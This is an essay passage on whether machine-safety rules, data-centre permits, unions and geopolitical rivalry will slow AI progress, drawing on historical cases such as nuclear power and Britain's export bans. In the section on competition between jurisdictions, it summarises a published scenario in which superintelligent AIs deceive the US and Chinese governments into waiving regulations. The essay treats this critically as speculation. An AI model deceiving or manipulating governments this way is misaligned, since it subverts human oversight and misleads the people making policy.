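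The effect on AI progress depends on how much income the laboratories would have had without the rules, which nobody can observe directly. If approval were easier, a laboratory might now be selling control software for hospital robots. But Shulman's survey of the economy suggests that the markets the rules leave open are large enough to keep a laboratory growing for years, and cost and unfinished technology would keep many machines out of hospitals even with easier approval.

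The lost share could also rise. If Erdil and Barnett are right that most of the value of AI lies in ordinary work, much of the remaining market will eventually be physical work such as driving, nursing and construction. If the lost share grew from 5% to 50% while spending doubled every year, the delay would grow from about one month to twelve. Spending might also grow more slowly once the laboratories had sold AI to most office workers, and each percentage point lost would then cause a longer delay. Rules on machines could therefore matter more to AI progress in the 2030s than they do now.

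Investors pay for data centres in the expectation of future income. If they came to believe that AI would never be allowed to do physical work, they might cut funding long before the laboratories lost any sales. But a company that can't sell robots may put the same money into software, and its general models would then improve slightly faster.

### Physical experiments

Erdil and Barnett point out that much research is manual. They reviewed 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, and judged that AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone, including one of the five most important. They conclude that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research.

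This argument is stronger for medicine than for AI, because cancer research needs a laboratory, while research on training algorithms is done on computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. Those experiments can be slow and expensive, but a pre-deployment rule doesn't apply to them because they don't put a machine near anyone.

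Some AI research needs physical equipment. Robotics researchers have to test their models on robots, and chip designers have to make and measure prototypes. Because the Machinery Regulation has a research exemption, European researchers face the rules mainly when they want to test a robot in a real workplace. This is a serious obstacle to developing a warehouse humanoid but has almost no effect on chatbot development.

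Christiano thought that if people were unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and later became willing, a very sudden acceleration was likely, because the models would have improved in the meantime. Any ban on using AI for AI research could create this risk, but a rule about physical machines doesn't, since laboratories can keep using their own models to write code and run experiments.

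### Chips and electricity

AI needs chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. Supplying all three takes physical work, so rules on robots could in principle slow the supply. This could matter a good deal if a developer has more automated researchers than it has computing power for their experiments. Erdil and Barnett argue that the only way past that bottleneck is to use AI throughout the chip industry and its suppliers.

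The rules probably don't slow chip factories much, because their machines already move wafers automatically in sealed areas with few people nearby. The chemical plants that purify materials for chips can already use learned controllers. Rules that require an operator would matter more for construction machinery and trucks carrying equipment. But that work takes up only part of the time needed to build a data centre, and a company can usually hire people to drive the vehicles.

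Permits for the data centre itself directly control an input to AI. A company may need planning permission for the building, an environmental permit for its generators, and a connection to the electricity grid. A pause in such permits, like the one in Texas in August 2026, can slow the training of every kind of model, including models that will never control a machine. Regulators don't have to consider whether the AI is safe, and may be worried only about noise, water or the price of electricity.

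A rough calculation shows how much a pause might matter. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every 7 months, and a six-month pause holds back a tenth of the new capacity. At the end of the pause, the world would have about 4.5% less computing power than it would have had otherwise, which puts it about two weeks behind. A company that had planned half of its new capacity in the affected area would be about two and a half months behind. The delay would reach the full six months only if the pause stopped all new capacity everywhere.

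A pause in data-centre permits would usually affect AI progress only after a delay, because a company that applies for a permit today may not switch on the chips for a year or more. It could use that time to find another site. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin after 2021, but companies could still build them in other countries. Moving is harder if many places impose limits at once, or if the company needs one very large site with its own power supply.

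A lasting shortage of computing power would slow AI progress more than delays to a few buildings. Developers have found better algorithms while their computing power was growing quickly, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that limits on electricity or capital could slow that growth. Fewer chips would mean fewer experiments as well as smaller training runs. If σ is well below 1, automated researchers could not make up for the missing experiments, and permit requirements for buildings and power lines would slow AI progress far more than any rule about the machines AI controls. If σ is close to 1 or above it, even those requirements might only delay the acceleration.

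## Would governments keep the rules if the gains were large?

Any estimate of how much the rules will slow AI must assume how long governments will keep them. If AI could make a country several times richer, its government would have a strong reason to remove rules that slow AI. But governments have kept some costly rules for decades, and there are historical examples on both sides.

### The case that the rules will give way

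Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, mainly because the gains would be so large. They think AI that could replace most human labour would be worth orders of magnitude more than any other recent invention, so companies and governments would look for ways round any rule that held it back. They also expect rivalry between states to weaken restrictions, since a country that restricted its own AI could fall behind militarily. And because better algorithms and chips keep making models cheaper to train, a government would need more and more surveillance to enforce a limit on training.

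They therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. A country may pay more for electricity if it gives up nuclear power, but giving up nuclear weapons may leave it at the mercy of a country that has them. Arms control has slowed the spread of these weapons without stopping it.

Their point about cheaper training doesn't apply to rules on machines, because a haulage company can't run a thousand driverless trucks in secret the way a developer might train a model. The comparison with arms control also supports their case less than it might seem to. Eighty years after the first atomic bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many others could have built them.

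Governments usually decide on one rule at a time, so they would weigh the gains from removing that rule, not the gains from AI as a whole. Suppose removing a rule against driverless trucks let them replace all 2 million American heavy-truck drivers, who earn about $57,000 a year each, and the trucks cost nothing to run. The saving would be $114 billion a year, or about $335 for each American. Each driver would lose $57,000 a year until they found other work, so the drivers would fight much harder to keep the rule than everyone else would to remove it.

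If AI as a whole made the economy four times as large, the gain would be roughly $270,000 a year for each American. The government could then pay every truck driver's full wage with about 0.1% of the gain. It would still have to choose to pay, and drivers have little reason to trust a promise to compensate them.

Pressure to relax the remaining rules should also grow as AI takes over other work. In the task model, opening a given group of tasks to AI adds far more to output when few other tasks are still closed to it. A rule that is easy to keep in 2026 might therefore become very expensive later.

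### Britain's ban on exporting machines

Erdil and Besiroglu admit that history offers few technologies that could have raised output tenfold. One of their closest matches is the machinery of the Industrial Revolution, which Britain tried to keep to itself. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists statutes covering textile machinery, metalworking tools, and equipment for making paper, glass and pottery. Skilled mechanics could not legally leave the country until the mid-1820s, and the ban on exporting textile machinery lasted until 1843, according to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*.

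Many workers left anyway. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* cites evidence to a parliamentary committee that about 16,000 British artisans arrived in France in 1822 and 1823. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's research, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Jeremy concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

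The ban may still have slowed the spread of the machines. French cotton mills had fewer spindles per worker than British ones, a rough sign of lower productivity, and some economic historians suggest the ban was partly responsible. Pseudoerasmus doubts this in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (2016), because the ban was probably porous and New England's textile industry was arguably more advanced than Britain's.

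Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery are a poor match for machine-safety rules. Britain was trying to stop foreigners from using machines in places where it had no police, whereas a pre-deployment rule applies at home, to machines that inspectors can see. Parliament also kept the restrictions for nearly 70 years after an act of 1774, despite all the smuggling, so the example is weak evidence that governments quickly drop rules that cost them money.

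British manufacturers also benefited from the ban. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage complained that it sacrificed machine makers to protect those manufacturers from foreign competition. The machine makers had a reason to campaign against it, as makers of driverless trucks now have a reason to campaign against operator requirements.

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is a closer match to California's tractor rule, because it also restricted machines at home by requiring a human to be present. Someone had to walk ahead of a steam vehicle on the road with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the flag requirement in 1878, but a person still had to walk in front until 1896. The rule lasted while road vehicles were slow and heavy, then ended within about two years of the first imported cars. This supports Erdil and Besiroglu's view better than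 the export ban does, because Parliament acted once the machines became worth having.

### Competition between jurisdictions

Carl Shulman thinks competition between countries would be a major reason for governments to relax their rules. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he argued that a few places with light rules would be enough to start an industrial boom. His example is the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi partly by offering businesses favourable conditions. He expects that it would let robots build factories if this could multiply its income a hundredfold, and that stricter countries would then relax their own rules. Governments that held back would also fear losing their military position.

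Shulman thinks the great powers might agree to slow down, perhaps so that the economy doubled every year instead of every month. But they would all have to agree, because otherwise each would fear that a rival was racing ahead. By contrast, individual countries restricted nuclear power without needing such an agreement.

His argument is stronger for goods than for local services. A robotic factory in Dubai can export solar panels to Boston, but driverless taxi rides, nursing, construction and most deliveries have to happen where the customer is. A country with strict rules could import the goods and go without the automated services, although its voters might envy what they saw abroad.

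American states already compete in this way, as when Uber moved its test cars from California to Arizona. But California did not propose allowing heavy driverless trucks until about eight years after Texas expressly allowed driverless vehicles. Competition may have contributed to the change, but slowly.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a group of forecasters, describes a much faster response. In one of its two endings, superintelligent AIs persuade each government, American and Chinese, in 2028 that its rival is building terrifying weapons. Both countries create special economic zones for factories and laboratories where "red tape is waived", and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Outside the zones, the US drug regulator still reviews new medicines at an "excruciatingly slow" speed, though faster than ever before.

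This is a story about what might happen, so it isn't evidence that governments would waive the rules. It also assumes that AI systems far more capable than people are advising both governments and deceiving them. But governments could plausibly use such zones to deregulate. A government could exempt a fenced industrial area, where few members of the public would be at risk, and keep the rules for city streets.

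### Rules that lasted for decades

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people often turn down valuable technologies. She lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value but have advanced slowly because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and vaccine research. By her account, the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

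Nuclear power is the best-known case. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s. No American reactor begun after 1978 entered commercial service until 2023. Shulman blames safety requirements that made reactors too expensive to compete, even though nuclear power was already much safer than fossil fuels. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also contributed, and utilities were cancelling reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

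The rules on nuclear power lasted partly because other fuels were available. Americans spend somewhat less than 2% of national income on electricity, so even halving its price would directly save them less than 1% of that income. Shulman adds that a country with light rules couldn't provide most of the benefit to the world, since France could not supply everyone with cheap electricity from its reactors.

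Germany's decision is harder to explain with the incentive argument. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022 and energy prices rose sharply, the government postponed the closure of its last three reactors by only three and a half months, to April 2023. Opposition to nuclear power had shaped German politics for decades, and the large but temporary gain from keeping the reactors open was not enough to overcome it.

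Demand for electricity has recently helped to loosen American nuclear rules. In May 2025, as technology companies sought more power for data centres, President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactor licences within 18 months. This fits Erdil and Besiroglu's view that governments respond when the gains grow, but the response took more than 40 years.

Noise was the main obstacle to supersonic flight. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with the booms. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for half a century. The ban hurt few powerful interests. Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to have a long commercial career, could still cross the Atlantic, and only 14 of the aircraft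 entered airline service. Saving wealthy passengers a few hours is also a far smaller gain than automating most work would be.

Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops rest on public distrust and on an approval process that gives national governments a vote. Since 2015 countries have also been able to ban cultivation on their own land, and more than half soon did. EU farmers grow only one such crop, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain. Farming produces less than 2% of the EU's output, so even if modified crops raised the value of farm output by a fifth, the economy would gain less than 0.4%.

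The EU also lets farmers import large amounts of genetically modified soya to feed their animals. An import ban would have raised the cost of meat, so governments restricted cultivation instead. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to relax the rules for some gene-edited plants, about 25 years after the strict policy began.

These gains are all far smaller than those Erdil and Besiroglu expect from AI, so the cases don't show that governments would turn down a fourfold rise in income. But the gains are comparable to what a country would get from relaxing any one machine-safety rule today. The saving from driverless trucks, for example, is probably closer to the saving from cheap nuclear power than to the gain from automating the whole economy. Rules on individual machines could therefore last for decades, at least while most of the economy still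 depends on human workers.

Human genetic modification is a better challenge to the argument from rivalry. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. But a government would have to wait about 20 years for genetically modified children to grow up, whereas a robot can start work the day it arrives.

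### Unions, cities and accidents

Unions have tried to add new rules as well as keep old ones. In 2025 the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, backed Nevada's SB 395, which would have required a human operator in heavy driverless vehicles. It did not become law. California's legislature passed similar bills in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. A new governor takes office in January 2027 and could sign a future bill.

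Such requirements can remain long after the worker is no longer needed. American railways kept firemen on many diesel locomotives for decades, although a diesel engine has no fire to tend. Union agreements protected most of these jobs, and some states required full crews by law.

Politicians who favour deregulation may also side with workers. In December 2024 Trump supported the dockworkers' union in its dispute over port automation, saying that the money saved was far less than the harm to American workers. His administration later made it easier to deploy driverless trucks. The size of the economic gain can't explain both positions, since automated ports would save money too.

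Some state and local politicians have also resisted driverless taxis. In July 2025 Boston city councillors debated an ordinance that would require the city to study the cars first and each car to carry a human safety operator. In early 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing limited services outside New York City, but she dropped the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Cities have less power where the state controls permits. For example, California let driverless taxis expand in San Francisco over the city's objections.

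After accidents involving self-driving cars, American authorities have mostly restricted the company involved. Arizona suspended Uber's tests after the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018, but other companies continued, and Waymo began a commercial service near Phoenix later that year. California suspended Cruise but not Waymo. Nuclear accidents have had much wider effects. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors, and Germany sped up its plan to close its own.

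Regulators can treat driverless cars differently because one company's software may be much safer than another's, and crash records can show the difference. A single crash also kills few people. If one faulty update killed hundreds of people in a day, politicians might react as they did to Fukushima.

### China and military exceptions

American officials often cite competition with China as a reason to relax the rules. When the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a new policy on driverless vehicles in April 2025, he said the country was in an innovation race with China. But this competition can also lead to new restrictions. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that bars Chinese automated-driving software from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year. The rule protects American developers from Chinese competition, which could help them but slow the use of driverless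 cars in the United States.

China has tightened its own rules despite its rivalry with the United States. In March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The next month, the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise "autonomous driving" and limited how they could use software updates to test driver assistance on customers' cars.

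Governments can also pursue military advantage without changing the civilian rules. US vehicle safety standards don't apply to vehicles made for and sold directly to the armed forces. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and EU machinery law excludes machines specially designed for military or police use. Armies can therefore buy learning robots that would need a conformity assessment before a warehouse could use them.

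These exceptions weaken the argument from rivalry. The US Navy kept building reactors for submarines during the decades when almost nobody built them for American power stations, and air forces flew supersonic jets while airlines could not fly at supersonic speed over land. A government that fears a rival's military robots can buy its own and still require operators for farm tractors.

Shulman could reply that military power would come to depend on the whole economy, because a country with a hundred times the industrial output could build a hundred times as many weapons. In that case, exempting only the army would not be enough. But the government would mainly need to exempt factories, mines and power plants, where fewer members of the public are nearby. It could keep the rules on taxis and hospital robots even in an intense arms race.

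### What happened in 2025 and 2026

If Erdil, Besiroglu and Shulman are right, we should expect governments to loosen rules most where the gains are largest, copy their neighbours, and keep the changes after accidents and elections. If machine rules instead follow the path of nuclear power, we should expect governments to loosen them only in limited and temporary ways, pass more operator requirements, and restrict a whole industry after a serious accident.

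| Rule | Change in 2025–2026 | How lasting is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning triangles for driverless trucks | Looser | The exemption expires in October 2031 |
| US vehicle standards, for Zoox | Looser | The exemption expires in July 2028 |
| US vehicle standards that assume a driver | Looser if adopted | The regulator has proposed changes but not finished them |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in machinery | Postponed and moved to machinery law | The new requirements must apply by August 2028 |
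| Texas rules for driverless vehicles | Tighter | A 2025 law introduced state authorisation |
| California's rules for remote drivers | Tighter | A 2026 law applies from July 2028 |
| California's operator rule for tractors | Unchanged | The state has kept it since 1977 |

The American federal government has loosened its rules, sometimes against strong opposition. Land Line reports that the truck exemption drew more than 400 comments, many of them hostile. But the main federal changes so far are exemptions that expire and proposals that a later administration could drop. The new laws in Texas and California are likely to last longer, though they set conditions for driverless vehicles rather than ban them.

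This record only weakly supports the incentive argument, because regulators loosened the rules before the economic gains were large. Party politics explains the timing better. The federal agency for truck safety refused to waive the triangle rule for Aurora under President Biden, then granted the waiver under Trump, although the economic value of driverless trucks hardly changed in between.

The opposing view doesn't fit the record well either. The operator bills in Nevada and California failed, and no American crash has led to restrictions on every driverless car. Zoox's exemption will be a better test when it expires in July 2028. If the company has thousands of cars on the road by then and the government still hesitates to renew the exemption, that would be evidence that large gains don't easily overcome the rules. The next presidential term, which begins in January 2029, will show whether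 looser federal rules can last through a change of president.
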